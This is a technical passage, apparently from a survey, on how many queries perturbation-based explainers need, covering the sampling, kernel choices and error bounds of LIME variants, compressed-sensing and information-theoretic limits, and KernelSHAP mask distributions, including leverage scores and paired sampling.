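| GLIME-Binomial | 128 | 0.952 | 0.596 | 0.533 | 0.493 |
| GLIME-Binomial | 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.772 | 0.725 | 0.661 |
| GLIME-Gauss | 128 | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.865 |
| GLIME-Gauss | 1,024 | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.910 |

GLIME-Binomial is most stable at σ = 0.25, the width where its masks should contain the least information, and its stability drops sharply as soon as the masks start to vary. The high stability at σ = 0.25 is therefore probably just a result of the masks barely varying. The scores don't prove this, because identical samples should score exactly 1 and these don't, so something else must have differed between runs.

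The documentation for ELI5, a Python explanation library, warns that a surrogate can score well because the similarity measure gives most samples very low values, which leaves an area around x that is "too small to be interesting".

The results at σ = 5 give a more realistic picture of how stable a mask-based ranking is without the effect of the weights. GLIME-Binomial keeps each feature with probability 0.51 there, so it is almost the same as unweighted LIME, and lists from runs of 1,024 queries share about 16 of 20 superpixels. GLIME-Gauss avoids identical samples because noise changes every sample. But it estimates slopes, so its stability does not show that the same number of queries is enough to learn the effect of removing a superpixel.

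### The released code uses another distance

The weight of 10⁻⁷⁰ depends on using Euclidean distance between masks, whereas the LIME package's image explainer uses cosine distance by default. Tan and colleagues switched to Euclidean distance, which the original 2016 paper suggested for images, but kept the default width of 0.25.

The two distances have very different scales. The cosine distance from x is 1 − √(k/d) when k of d features are kept, so it cannot exceed 1 however many features there are. The Euclidean distance is √m, where m is the number of features removed, so it is about 7 when a mask removes half of 100 superpixels. A width of 0.25 is moderate for cosine distance but extremely narrow for Euclidean distance.

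Garreau and Mardaoui write out the cosine weights. If a mask removes a share t of the superpixels, its weight is

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 · 0.25²)).

A mask that removes half the superpixels has a weight of 0.50, and even one that removes nearly all of them has a weight of at least 0.0003. The released kernel also includes a square root, visible in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, which halves the exponent compared with the formula in the GLIME paper. With Euclidean distance, the square root would only raise the weight from 10⁻⁷⁰ to 10⁻³⁵, so the choice of distance matters far more.

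With the cosine weights, the effective share of the sample is about 89% for 20 features and 97% for 100. The ridge penalty is harmless too, since with 1,000 samples weighted around 0.5 it shrinks a coefficient by less than 1%. Garreau and Mardaoui also argue that the penalty is negligible when n is much larger than d. They checked their theory on a handwritten digit, using a model that returned 1 if a chosen set of pixels was bright and 0 otherwise. Five runs of LIME, each with 1,000 samples and the default penalty, gave coefficients close to those they had calculated without a penalty. This is only one very simple model, but the coefficients would not have matched if the penalty had pulled them to zero.

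For image LIME without the penalty, the theoretical bound on a sufficient number of samples grows like ε⁻² d⁷ e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width, and has no factor of 2^d. Cosine weights depend on the share of features removed, so they do not vanish as d grows. However, e^(4/ν²) is about 6 × 10²⁷ at ν = 0.25, and Garreau and Mardaoui describe the guarantee as poor when d is large or ν is small.

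The released image explainer's kernel is too wide rather than too narrow, so distant samples still count heavily. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of masks have weights between 0.34 and 0.67, and the weighting lowers the average number of removed superpixels only from 50 to about 49, so the explanation still describes how the model behaves on pictures with half their content missing.

Several of GLIME's conclusions still hold. A Euclidean kernel on masks becomes useless at narrow widths, and the number of samples it wastes grows exponentially with d. LIME's samples are not local, and weighting is a bad way to make them local. Drawing from the desired distribution reaches the same target without the waste. Two of GLIME's claims do not hold: that vanishing weights explain the instability of image LIME at its default settings, and that 200 to 400 masks are enough for a meaningful ranking.

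### Sampling from a ball around x

LEMON, a method from 2023, applies the same idea to numeric columns. It draws a random direction by generating d Gaussian numbers and dividing the vector by its length. It then draws a distance r with probability proportional to K(r) · r^(d−1), where K is the kernel and r^(d−1) accounts for the greater room at larger distances, and moves x by r in that direction. A maximum radius cuts off the small fraction of samples that would fall farthest away. All samples count equally in the fit, and the surrogate is still linear.

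HF-LIME keeps this sampler and changes the surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026) uses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which add up "hinge" functions such as max(0, x₁ − 3). Each hinge is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, so the surrogate can bend at that threshold.

One experiment compared LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on five datasets with 9 to 32 columns. For each dataset, each method explained a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a neural network, using six kernel widths from 0.1 to 4. Error was the root-mean-square difference between surrogate and model on 50,000 fresh samples from the ball. On average, LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% below LEMON's and 65% below LIME's. HF-LIME did worse than LEMON in only two of the 90 settings.

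Since LIME and LEMON both fit linear surrogates, the difference between them comes from the samples. The results for random forests at a kernel width of 1 suggest that the number of columns matters:

| Dataset | Columns | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.054 |
| Liver | 11 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.065 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Credit | 15 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
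| Breast cancer | 32 | 0.265 | 0.072 | 0.036 |

LEMON reduces the error by 11% to 23% on the four smaller datasets and by 73% on the largest. For the other two models, the reductions are 7% to 22% on the smaller datasets and 43% to 46% on the largest. LIME's weighting also leaves fewer useful samples as the number of columns, d, grows. If its samples follow a standard normal distribution centred on x, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 leaves an effective share of (3/4)^(d/2). That is 27% for 9 columns but only 1% for 32, or about 50 useful samples out of 5,000 to fit 33 coefficients. However, only one dataset has more than 15 columns, and it differs from the others in more than size.

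The averages also include widths at which the ball is not local. With LIME's default of 0.75√d, a Gaussian sampler places points about 0.75d from x. For the breast cancer data that is 24 standard deviations, while two random training rows are only about 8 apart. LIME draws its samples where the data are, so at this width the test mostly measures how well it extrapolates. LEMON and HF-LIME trained on the same kind of distant samples that the test uses. This probably explains why LIME's error for naive Bayes on the breast cancer data is 0.513 and LEMON's is 0.001. That far from the data, the classifier's output is most likely constant, so LEMON can fit it easily.

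A low error also doesn't guarantee that the reported scores are right. Shrestha and colleagues compute a feature's score by aggregating the coefficients of all hinges that involve it. If aggregating means adding, the coefficients for a linear effect can cancel out. The function x₁ − 3 equals max(0, x₁ − 3) − max(0, 3 − x₁), whose coefficients, 1 and −1, add up to zero. The surrogate would match the model perfectly, but the explanation would give the feature no importance.

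Sampling from a ball also leaves its interior mostly empty. Tan and colleagues found that the fidelity of their noise-based explanations peaked at a radius larger than their chosen σ, as expected if samples with d features lie in a shell of radius about σ√d. To explain a neighbourhood of radius ε, a user should therefore set σ to about ε/√d, which is a tenth of the radius for 100 features.

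## How many queries does an explanation need in principle?

Sampling in the right place makes each query more useful, but the number of queries needed also depends on what the explainer is trying to learn. The exponential counts apply to learning the whole function. If we know nothing about the form of the twenty-word spam filter, we could query all but one of its masks and still not know the output for the last one. Using fewer queries requires either assuming something about the model or trying to learn less than the whole function.

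### Linear functions and gradients

If the model is exactly linear in the mask, like the surrogate that LIME fits, d + 1 well-chosen queries determine its d + 1 coefficients, β₀ to β_d. The simplest choice is to query x itself and the d masked versions of x that each remove one feature. Removing feature j lowers the output by exactly βⱼ, and subtracting every βⱼ from the output at x gives the intercept β₀. With fewer queries, there are more unknowns than equations.

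Because of the OR term in the spam filter, the scores depend on whether words are removed or added. Removing one word at a time from the full email gives scores of 0.4 and 0.2 for words 1 and 2 but zero for words 3 and 4, because either of those two is enough to satisfy the OR. Adding each word on its own to an empty email also takes 21 queries, but it gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The first set of scores predicts an output of 0.4 for the empty email instead of 0.1, and the second predicts 1.3 for the full email instead of 1. One extra query would reveal the mismatch in either case, but not which scores to prefer.

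A gradient requires a weaker assumption, that f is smooth at x. For each coordinate, the explainer takes a small step h along that axis and computes a finite difference,

(f(x + h·eⱼ) − f(x)) / h,

where eⱼ is a unit step along axis j. This again takes d + 1 queries, one for x and one per coordinate. The error is about h/2 times the second derivative, so smaller steps are better until rounding takes over. If inputs and outputs are of order 1 and the outputs are accurate to seven digits, the best step is somewhere near 0.001. A service that rounds its scores to two decimals would return a difference of zero for most steps of that size.

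Finite differences take 150,529 queries for an ImageNet picture. A user with access to the network's internals can get all the slopes from one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, which takes as much compute as a few ordinary runs. Neither approach helps with a random forest, because its output is constant between jumps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

### Regression on noisy copies

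The gradient at a single point can be misleading if the model's slope fluctuates over short distances. C-LIME, the regression on Gaussian noise, averages over these fluctuations. Agarwal and colleagues show that with unlimited samples its coefficient for coordinate j is

Cov(f(a), aⱼ) / s²,

where a is a noisy copy of x and s is the standard deviation of the noise. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, is what makes this equal to SmoothGrad's average gradient.

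The two methods reach this common target at different costs. To get within ε of it with probability 1 − δ, SmoothGrad needs on the order of ln(d/δ)/ε² gradient evaluations, while the bound for C-LIME is of order d·ln(d/δ)/ε² queries if x and s are fixed. The extra factor of d makes sense because a gradient evaluation returns d numbers and a query returns one. (The proof for SmoothGrad controls each coordinate separately, which would really require d times more samples than stated. The bound itself still holds, because a standard inequality for averages of bounded vectors gives it directly.)

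The bound for C-LIME is very pessimistic. For 15 standardised features with s = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 128,000 queries times an unspecified constant. Agarwal and colleagues trained small neural networks on three datasets with between 2 and 15 features, and found that C-LIME and SmoothGrad agreed closely at about 100 samples each.

The experiments also contradict the bound on the effect of the noise level s. The bound grows as s approaches zero, but smaller noise led to faster agreement. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis causes the mismatch. It probably arises because a smooth model is almost linear very close to x, and d + 1 exact outputs determine a linear function, whereas the proof treats the variation in the outputs as if it were random error. Convergence was slower for a less accurate version of one network, so the number of queries needed also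 depends on the model.

A hundred samples for 15 features is about seven per coefficient. At the same ratio, an explanation of all 150,528 pixel values would take about a million queries. Regression therefore needs far fewer queries than covering the neighbourhood, but the number still grows at least in proportion to d.

### What sparsity saves

The number of queries can fall well below d if only a few features matter. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 features affects the output. An explainer can remove half the features and check whether the output changes, which shows which half contains the relevant one. It then splits that half in two and repeats. Ten queries are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, whereas removing each feature alone could take 999.

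Halving is harder when several features are relevant, because both halves may contain some of them, but we can still count the possible sets. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k features out of d, so identifying the right set takes log₂ C(d, k) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. When k is much smaller than d, this is roughly k·log₂(d/k), an approximation that is too low by a few bits.

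| Features (d) | Ways to choose 5 | Bits needed to name them | Queries for a full linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15,504 | 14 | 21 |
| 100 | 75 million | 26 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 trillion | 43 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 60 | 10,001 |

If a model returns only a yes-or-no label, each query gives at most one bit, so naming 5 features out of 100 with certainty takes at least 27 queries. Each tenfold increase in the number of features adds only about 17 bits. A score can carry more than one bit, so fewer queries might be enough.

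Compressed sensing, a theory from the mid-2000s, explains how to use this saving without asking the questions one at a time. In a linear model, the output for a random mask is the sum of the scores of the features it keeps, so each query gives some information about every feature. Two explanations with k features each can differ in at most 2k of their d scores, so the masks only have to distinguish between sets of scores that differ in at most that many places. On the order of k·log(d/k) random masks can do this with high probability.

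The regression method must also favour sparse solutions. With fewer queries than coefficients, infinitely many linear functions fit the outputs perfectly, and the least-squares criterion does not distinguish the sparse one from the rest. The lasso adds a penalty that favours sparse solutions.

All of this assumes that the model itself depends on few features near x. If the other 95 features each have a small effect, their combined effect acts as noise in every output, and finding the five features with the largest effects takes more queries.

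### Explanation as communication

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, apply this kind of counting to LIME and KernelSHAP. They treat an explanation as a message sent over a noisy channel. The message is the set of k features that matter, each mask is one use of the channel, and the model's output is the received signal. In their main case, the output is a linear function of the mask plus Gaussian noise.

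The capacity of the line is the largest amount of information, in bits, that one query can give about the scores on average. For the linear model with Gaussian noise, it is at most

½ · log₂(1 + V/N),

where N is the variance of the noise and V is the largest variance that uncertainty about the scores can produce in the output for any mask. If V is 100 times N, a query can carry at most 3.3 bits. Naming 5 features out of 100 then takes at least 8 queries, and naming 5 out of 1,000 takes at least 13. A dense explanation is much more expensive. Specifying all 100 scores, with 20 possible values for each, takes 432 bits and therefore at least 130 queries.

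Karakaya and Ercetin's first main theorem, the converse, applies below such a minimum. If the message requires more bits per query than the capacity, the probability of getting the set wrong is at least 1 − exp(−An) for some positive constant A. No amount of computation or choice of masks avoids this, even if the explainer picks each mask after seeing the earlier outputs.

The converse describes a limit in which the number of possible explanations grows with n, so it does not give an error rate for a particular picture. Fano's inequality, a textbook result, gives a lower bound on that rate. If the queries supply I bits and the message needs H, the error probability is at least 1 − (I + 1)/H. Four queries at 3.3 bits each supply about 13 bits, so no method could name the right 5 features out of 100 more than about 55% of the time.

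The second theorem, the achievability result, is about an exhaustive search that fits a least-squares regression to every possible set of k features and keeps the set with the smallest error. According to the theorem, the search finds the right set with a probability that approaches 1 whenever the required bits per query are below capacity.

This theorem is too strong as stated. With n masks, each feature has a record of n zeros and ones that shows when it was present. If there are more than 2ⁿ features, some share the same record, and no method can tell those apart. Finding one relevant feature among more than 2ⁿ requires more than one bit per query, so it should be impossible. But when the noise is weak, the capacity is well above one bit, and the theorem implies that the search succeeds. The mistake is that the capacity also counts information about the sizes of the scores. For example,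 querying x itself reveals the sum of all the scores but nothing about which features they belong to.

The converse, by contrast, becomes weak as the noise goes to zero, because the capacity grows without limit and the formula's minimum number of queries falls towards zero. Most models are deterministic, so this is the usual case, but counting the possible outputs still gives a minimum. The spam filter has only eight possible outputs, so four queries can produce at most 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences of answers. There are 4,845 ways to choose four words out of twenty, so at least five queries are necessary. More generally, a noiseless linear model with k relevant features has at most 2^k outputs. Each query then gives at most k bits about which features matter, so the minimum is about log₂(d/k) queries.

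Regression needs far more queries than these minimums. For the spam filter, a rough calculation suggests that unweighted least squares on random masks would usually rank the right four words highest after about 40 queries. That is eight times the minimum but a tiny fraction of the million masks.

### Exhaustive search, lasso and least squares

Karakaya and Ercetin measured the gap between the theoretical minimum number of queries and the number that practical methods need in a simulation. They used 12 features, of which 2 had random non-zero scores, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outputs. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits. Each method received the same random masks and outputs, and succeeded only if it identified the right pair.

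Exhaustive search went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding near the paper's estimate of the information threshold, which is close to k·log(d/k), or 3.6 with natural logarithms and 5.2 in bits. The lasso, used as a stand-in for LIME, needed more queries. Ordinary least squares, the stand-in for KernelSHAP, needed the most, as expected, because it cannot determine its 12 coefficients with fewer than 12 queries.

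The ordering is plausible, but the example is tiny. Exhaustive search needed 66 regressions here and would need 75 million to select 5 features out of 100. KernelSHAP also doesn't assume that few features matter, so this test penalises it for not using information it would not normally have.

### Smaller patches need more queries

The same reasoning suggests that a fixed number of queries limits how finely an explainer can divide a picture. Karakaya and Ercetin tested this on a standard photograph of an astronaut. They replaced the image classifier with a formula that sums the brightness of the pixels in a rectangle around the face and adds noise, so the correct explanation is the face. They cut the picture into varying numbers of superpixels, ran 300 queries each time, fitted a ridge regression and measured the correlation between the estimated and correct scores.

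The correlation was high with few superpixels, began to fall around 150 and collapsed near 300. In a separate illustration with 800 queries, an explanation with about 60 superpixels located the face, while one that scored about 10,000 pixels separately did not. This is one argument for grouping pixels into regions before sampling.

Karakaya and Ercetin interpret the collapse as the point where the explanation contains more information than the queries can supply. However, ridge regression estimates a coefficient for every superpixel, and least squares becomes unreliable when the number of coefficients approaches the number of queries. That alone would explain a collapse near 300. If the face covered 15 of 300 superpixels, identifying those 15 would take about 83 bits, or less than 0.3 bits per query. Unless the noise was very strong, a method that looked for a sparse explanation could have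 kept working past that point.

Their second test on the photograph is closer to the theory because it uses the lasso and directly estimates the information in the outputs. The correlation stayed high as long as this estimate exceeded the number of bits needed to identify the relevant superpixels, and fell sharply once the estimate dropped below that number. Although the photograph is real, the model is again artificial, with outputs generated from the linear formula plus Gaussian noise. The test therefore supports the theory where its assumptions hold, but does not show that a trained image classifier satisfies them.

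The theory also holds k fixed as the superpixels get smaller, which is unrealistic for a picture. A face that covers 3 of 60 superpixels will cover about 30 of 600. Specifying which 3 of 60 superpixels it covers takes 15 bits. With k fixed at 3, going to 600 superpixels would raise this only to 25 bits, but specifying 30 of 600 takes 168. When k grows in proportion to d, so does k·log(d/k), and sparsity no longer changes how the number of queries scales with d. Logarithmic growth is more realistic for a table with many irrelevant columns than for a picture cut into ever smaller pieces.

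### Misfit is not noise

Real models are rarely linear in the mask. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the difference between the model and the best linear surrogate as additional Gaussian noise, which keeps the formulas simple. But Gaussian noise destroys the most information for a given variance, so the calculation can underestimate the capacity and therefore can't prove that an explanation is impossible.

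A simulation compared the effects of noise and genuine curvature when there were fewer queries than features. The output was a sparse linear function plus a quadratic term made of pairwise products of mask entries. With noise alone, both ridge regression and the lasso went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding as the noise fell, and the lasso succeeded at higher noise levels than ridge regression. With the quadratic term and no noise, both methods kept making errors even when the linear part was much stronger than the quadratic part.

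Part of this persistent error comes from how the simulation defines the right answer, so more queries would not remove it. Over random masks with a keep probability of 1/2, the best linear approximation of a product z₁z₂ is ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ¼, so features that appear only in the quadratic term also get non-zero coefficients in the surrogate. The simulation counts only the features in the linear term as correct, so it marks a method wrong for ranking one of the others highly, even though that feature affects the output.

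### Finding the best k features for any model

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) do not assume that the model is linear or sparse. They look for the linear function with at most k non-zero coefficients that best fits the model near x, even if that fit is poor. They also require the function to match the model exactly at x, a condition they call anchoring. In one of their examples, a two-feature explanation of a customer's 8% loan rate attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history.

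All features in this framework have two possible values. The samples follow the same distribution as in GLIME-Binomial, with a parameter c = 1/σ², so a larger c keeps them closer to x. Koriche and colleagues prove that with high probability the average error on the sample is close to the true average error, for all candidate explanations at once, if the number of samples is at least

(k + 1)⁴ / (4ε²) · (16·ln(2d) + ln(2/δ)).

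The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, even though the model can be any bounded function. For k = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.9 million samples with 100 features and 4.1 million with 1,000, an increase of about 40%. But the constants are too large for practical use. With 20 features, the formula requires 2 million samples, about twice the number of possible inputs. Koriche and colleagues report that much smaller samples work in practice.

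The theorem guarantees the quality of the fit, but not which features the explanation uses. If two features are nearly interchangeable, explanations that use either one may fit equally well.

Finding the best k features in a given sample is a separate, computational problem. Koriche and colleagues compare two approaches:

- Mixed-integer programming searches over the possible sets of features and can prove that it has found the best one, but the running time may grow exponentially.
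- Iterative hard thresholding repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error and then keeps only k of them, while preserving the match at x. Its running time is polynomial, but it may miss the best set.

The theoretical guarantee for the fast method is weak. Its error bound includes the best achievable error on the sample multiplied by 1 + 81k·cosh²(c/2), which is 406 for k = 5 even at c = 0. It also needs more samples as c grows, because each feature then changes in fewer of them. At c = 3, each feature changes in less than 5% of samples on average.

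In experiments on classification and regression tasks, the two approaches performed almost equally well, rarely differing by more than a few hundredths in relevance error, the main measure. Relevance error is how much the model's outputs differ from f(x) on inputs that the explanation cannot distinguish from x. The exact search proved its answer optimal within seconds on small and medium problems but not on the largest, while the fast method was the quickest of all the explainers tested.

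Both methods had a lower relevance error than LIME across different values of k, c and the sample size, partly because they are designed to reduce that error and LIME is not. LIME sometimes had a lower average error over the whole neighbourhood, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to LIME not having to match the model at x.

These results are compatible with the clear advantage of exhaustive search in Karakaya and Ercetin's simulation, which used barely enough queries and counted any wrong feature as a failure. Koriche and colleagues measured how well the explanation describes the model, so replacing one feature with a nearly equivalent one lowers their measure only slightly. A better search matters most when queries are scarce and the user needs exactly the right set of features.

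## How few features should each perturbation change?

An explainer has to choose how many features each query changes, as well as how many queries to make. Changing only a few features keeps the sample close to x, as a local explanation requires, but each query then gives information about fewer features. Sarpong and Commey point out that this choice also determines which neighbourhood the explanation describes.

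### Sparse changes stay close

Squared distances add up across features, so changing m features by r each moves a sample a distance of r√m from x. For masks, where r is 1, removing one feature moves the sample a distance of 1, and removing ten moves it about 3.2.

The same rule roughly predicts distances between pictures. Suppose that 100 superpixels contribute equally to a picture's squared length and that removed superpixels turn black. Removing half of them moves the picture by √0.5, or about 0.71, of its length, close to the 0.7 that Tan and colleagues measured on ImageNet. Removing one moves it by only 0.1 of its length.

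There are also few enough sparse perturbations to try them all. With d features, there are d ways to change one and d(d − 1)/2 ways to change two. For the twenty-word spam filter that is 20 and 190, so testing every removal of up to two words takes 211 queries, including x itself. For 100 features it takes 5,051. But there are 161,700 ways to remove three features out of 100, so complete coverage is practical only for a small part of the neighbourhood. Even there, a single change may be drastic, since a mask removes a whole word or patch.

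The common designs differ mainly in how many features they remove. Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and takes d + 1 queries. A second design removes a small fixed number of features, m, chosen at random for each mask. A third removes each feature independently with probability 1 − p, so it removes d(1 − p) features on average. Setting p = 1/2 gives the masks used in image LIME, which remove half the features on average. In GLIME-Binomial, a kernel width of about 0.58 corresponds to p = 0.95.

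If each of 20 features is kept independently with probability p = 0.95, masks remove one feature on average, but 36% remove none and 26% remove two or more. If the model is deterministic, repeat queries of the unchanged x are wasted. Removing a fixed number of features avoids this, but the explainer must then query x separately. When every mask keeps the same number of features, raising the intercept changes the regression's predictions in the same way as raising all the coefficients equally, so the two effects can't be separated.

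### What sparse masks cost

Suppose that the model's output contains random noise with variance s². Of n outputs, about np come from masks that keep feature j and n(1 − p) from masks that remove it. Because the masks treat the other features independently, those features roughly balance out between the two groups, and the coefficient of feature j is close to the difference between the group averages. Its variance is therefore about

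s²/(np) + s²/(n(1 − p)) = s² / (n·p(1 − p)).

This is 4s²/n at p = 0.5 and 21s²/n at p = 0.95. With 400 queries and 20 features, half-density masks split the outputs 200 to 200, for a standard error of 0.10s. At p = 0.95 the split is 380 to 20, and the small group raises the standard error to 0.23s. (Estimating the other coefficients at the same time adds about 3% to both.)

| Share removed | Features removed, d = 20 | Typical distance from x | Standard error, n = 400 | Queries for a standard error of 0.10s |
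|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.23s | 2,105 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.17s | 1,111 |
| 25% | 5 | 2.2 | 0.12s | 533 |
| 50% | 10 | 3.2 | 0.10s | 400 |

Removing more features per mask reduces the variance a lot at first, then by less and less. When masks remove only a few features, the variance is roughly s²d/(nm), so removing two at a time instead of one nearly halves the number of queries needed. Going from a quarter of the features to half saves only another 25% of the queries and puts the samples 41% farther from x. Noise reduction alone is therefore a weak reason to go all the way to half.

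Leave-one-out has a larger standard error than the table's first row. Repeating its 21 queries 19 times uses 399 queries and gives a standard error of 0.32s, because each score is the difference between two averages of only 19 outputs.

This drawback depends on noise, which can come from a language model that samples its answers or a method that draws new reference values for every query. But most classifiers are deterministic, and if such a model is also additive (a sum of separate effects), any d + 1 linearly independent masks give the exact coefficients, however sparse or dense the masks are. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) note the equivalent result for KernelSHAP in *Shapley Values*. The trade-off between sparse and dense masks therefore comes from noise and departures from additivity.

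Departures from additivity behave somewhat differently from noise, and sparser masks can make some scores more precise and others less so. In the spam filter, the misfit from the OR term shrinks as the masks become sparser, because fewer of them remove both word 3 and word 4. With 400 masks and no noise, a rough calculation gives a standard error of 0.0075 for every word at p = 0.5. At p = 0.95, it falls to 0.003 for the words outside the OR term but rises to 0.014 for words 3 and 4, because few masks remove both. The regression's target coefficient for these two words also changes, from 0.15 to 0.015.

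### Averaging is more sensitive than regression

Some methods average the outputs instead of fitting a regression. For feature j, they first multiply each output by 1/p if the mask keeps the feature and by −1/(1 − p) if the mask removes it. The average estimates the effect of adding feature j when every other feature is present with probability p, which game theorists call the weighted Banzhaf value.

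Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove that if the outputs lie between −C and C, the total error over all d scores stays below ε with probability 1 − δ after

4dC² / (ε² · min(p, 1 − p)²) · ln(2/δ)

queries, provided ε is small enough. Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.95 multiplies this number by 100, compared with 5.3 in the variance formula. Most of the difference comes from a loose step that replaces an average with a maximum. Computing the average exactly puts p(1 − p) in the denominator and brings the factor back to 5.3.

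A more serious drawback of averaging is that the whole output acts as noise, even when the model is deterministic and additive. For the spam filter with 400 masks at p = 0.95, the standard error of each score is about 0.22, more than the effect of word 2. Subtracting the mean output first reduces the error to about 0.02, because most outputs are close to 1. Li and colleagues' algorithm, Adalina, also subtracts an average, which it estimates from the same queries.

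### KernelSHAP mixes the two extremes

KernelSHAP has no single mask density. Its weight for one mask, multiplied by the number of masks of that size, gives each size a total weight proportional to

1 / (|z| · (d − |z|)),

where |z| is the number of features kept. *RelShap* (2026) describes how the implementation draws masks in line with these weights, or simply tries every mask if the budget allows it.

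At d = 20, about 30% of the weight falls on the 40 masks that keep or remove a single feature, which half-density sampling would almost never draw. Half of that 30% goes to masks that remove one feature and so stay close to x, and the other half goes to masks that remove 19. Because the weights are symmetric, the average mask still removes half the features. This weighting suits the Shapley value, which covers sets of every size, but it does not make the explanation local.

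Until recently the choice of sizes was a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, derive a different distribution from regression theory. The leverage score of a data point measures how strongly that point can pull the fitted model towards its own output, and sampling in proportion to leverage is a standard way to solve a large regression from a small part of its data. Computing the scores normally requires the whole dataset, which here has 2^d − 2 rows. Musco and Witter prove that for the Shapley regression each score is simply

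1 / C(d, |z|).

The leverages of all masks of any given size therefore sum to 1. Sampling by leverage means drawing a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1, then drawing a random mask of that size.

A third option is the geometric mean of the two distributions. For 20 features they compare as follows:

| Distribution | Masks that keep or remove one feature | Masks that keep ten |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP weights | 30% | 2.8% |
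| Geometric mean | 18% | 4.0% |
| Leverage scores | 11% | 5.3% |
| Independent removal, p = 0.5 | 0.004% | 18% |

Musco and Witter's algorithm, Leverage SHAP, uses on the order of d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) queries. With probability 1 − δ, the squared error of its linear fit is then at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The squared error of the scores, relative to their squared length, is at most ε·γ, where γ measures how poorly a linear function with the exact Shapley values as coefficients fits the model. For an additive model, γ is zero, so the scores are exact.

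*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proved the first guarantees of this kind for KernelSHAP itself. In its bounds, KernelSHAP's weights are worse than leverage scores by at most a factor of about log d, and for some models they are better by a factor of up to d/log d. For estimators that average rather than fit a regression, Li and colleagues show that the geometric mean uniquely minimises their bound, while the other two distributions give bounds larger by a factor of log d. These results do not establish one distribution as best for every model and estimator.

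Experiments give leverage scores a modest advantage. Musco and Witter trained boosted trees on eight datasets, for which a specialised algorithm computes exact Shapley values, and measured the relative squared error of each method over 100 runs. With ten queries per feature, the median errors on four of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
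|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.041 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| Correlated | 0.041 | 0.0085 | 0.0048 |
| NHANES | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 0.088 | 0.016 | 0.0092 |

After taking square roots, the typical error on Communities is 30% of the scores' length for the basic version, 13% for the library and 10% for Leverage SHAP, so the library's improvements matter more there than the change of distribution. Some of the drop from 13% to 10% may also come from fixing the number of masks of each size in advance, as the tested version of Leverage SHAP does, rather than from the change of distribution. Musco and Witter acknowledge that their proof does not strictly cover this version.

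Chen and colleagues compared the three distributions on tree models too, and found that they performed broadly similarly. Leverage scores did slightly better than the geometric mean and beat KernelSHAP's weights by a wider margin. But Chen and colleagues also constructed a model for which the geometric mean does much better than the other two, so the best choice depends on the model.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

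Most of the library's advantage over basic KernelSHAP probably comes from paired sampling, which queries the complement of every mask. For a 20-word text, if one mask keeps words 1 to 5, the next keeps words 6 to 20. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

Pairing works because the Shapley regression then depends only on the difference f(z) − f(1 − z). For an interaction between two features, this difference is

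z₁z₂ − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) = z₁ + z₂ − 1,

which is linear. The part of the interaction that a linear surrogate cannot fit has cancelled out. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if a model has no interactions among three or more features, d − 1 suitably independent masks and their complements give the exact Shapley values. Two further queries provide the outputs with all features present and all removed.

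The spam filter satisfies this condition, because z₃ OR z₄ equals z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄. Forty queries are therefore enough to find its exact Shapley values, which are 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 for the first four words and zero for the rest.

Another method reaches the same result with the same 40 queries by adding the words one at a time in any order and then again in reverse. In the order 1 to 20, word 3 gets the full 0.3 of the OR term because it comes before word 4. In the reverse order word 4 gets it, and averaging the two gives each word 0.15. Mayer and Wüthrich show that when a model splits into groups of features with no interactions between groups, a single pass of this permutation method gives each group the correct total, which paired KernelSHAP does not guarantee.

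Pairing also helps with models that have more complex interactions. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that paired KernelSHAP returns the same Shapley estimates as a paired regression that includes a term for every pair of features, as long as there are enough distinct masks to fit the larger regression. *ShapleyOG* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for Gaussian processes, which are flexible probabilistic models. With paired masks, its Shapley estimates depend only on the differences between the paired outputs.

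Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing each mask with its complement never increases the variance in large samples, but they compare n pairs with n single masks, so the paired version uses twice as many queries. Li and colleagues give both versions the same number of queries and show that, for averaging estimators, pairing reduces the error whenever the outputs for a mask and its complement have a positive product on average. A model that returns probabilities always meets this condition. If the output can change sign, pairing can make the estimates worse, and their experiments include such cases.

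KernelSHAP can draw the same mask more than once, and it usually weights each mask by how often it was drawn. Two masks of the same size can therefore get different weights by chance. As a smaller refinement, *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, recommends replacing these counts with weights calculated from the probability of drawing each mask at least once.

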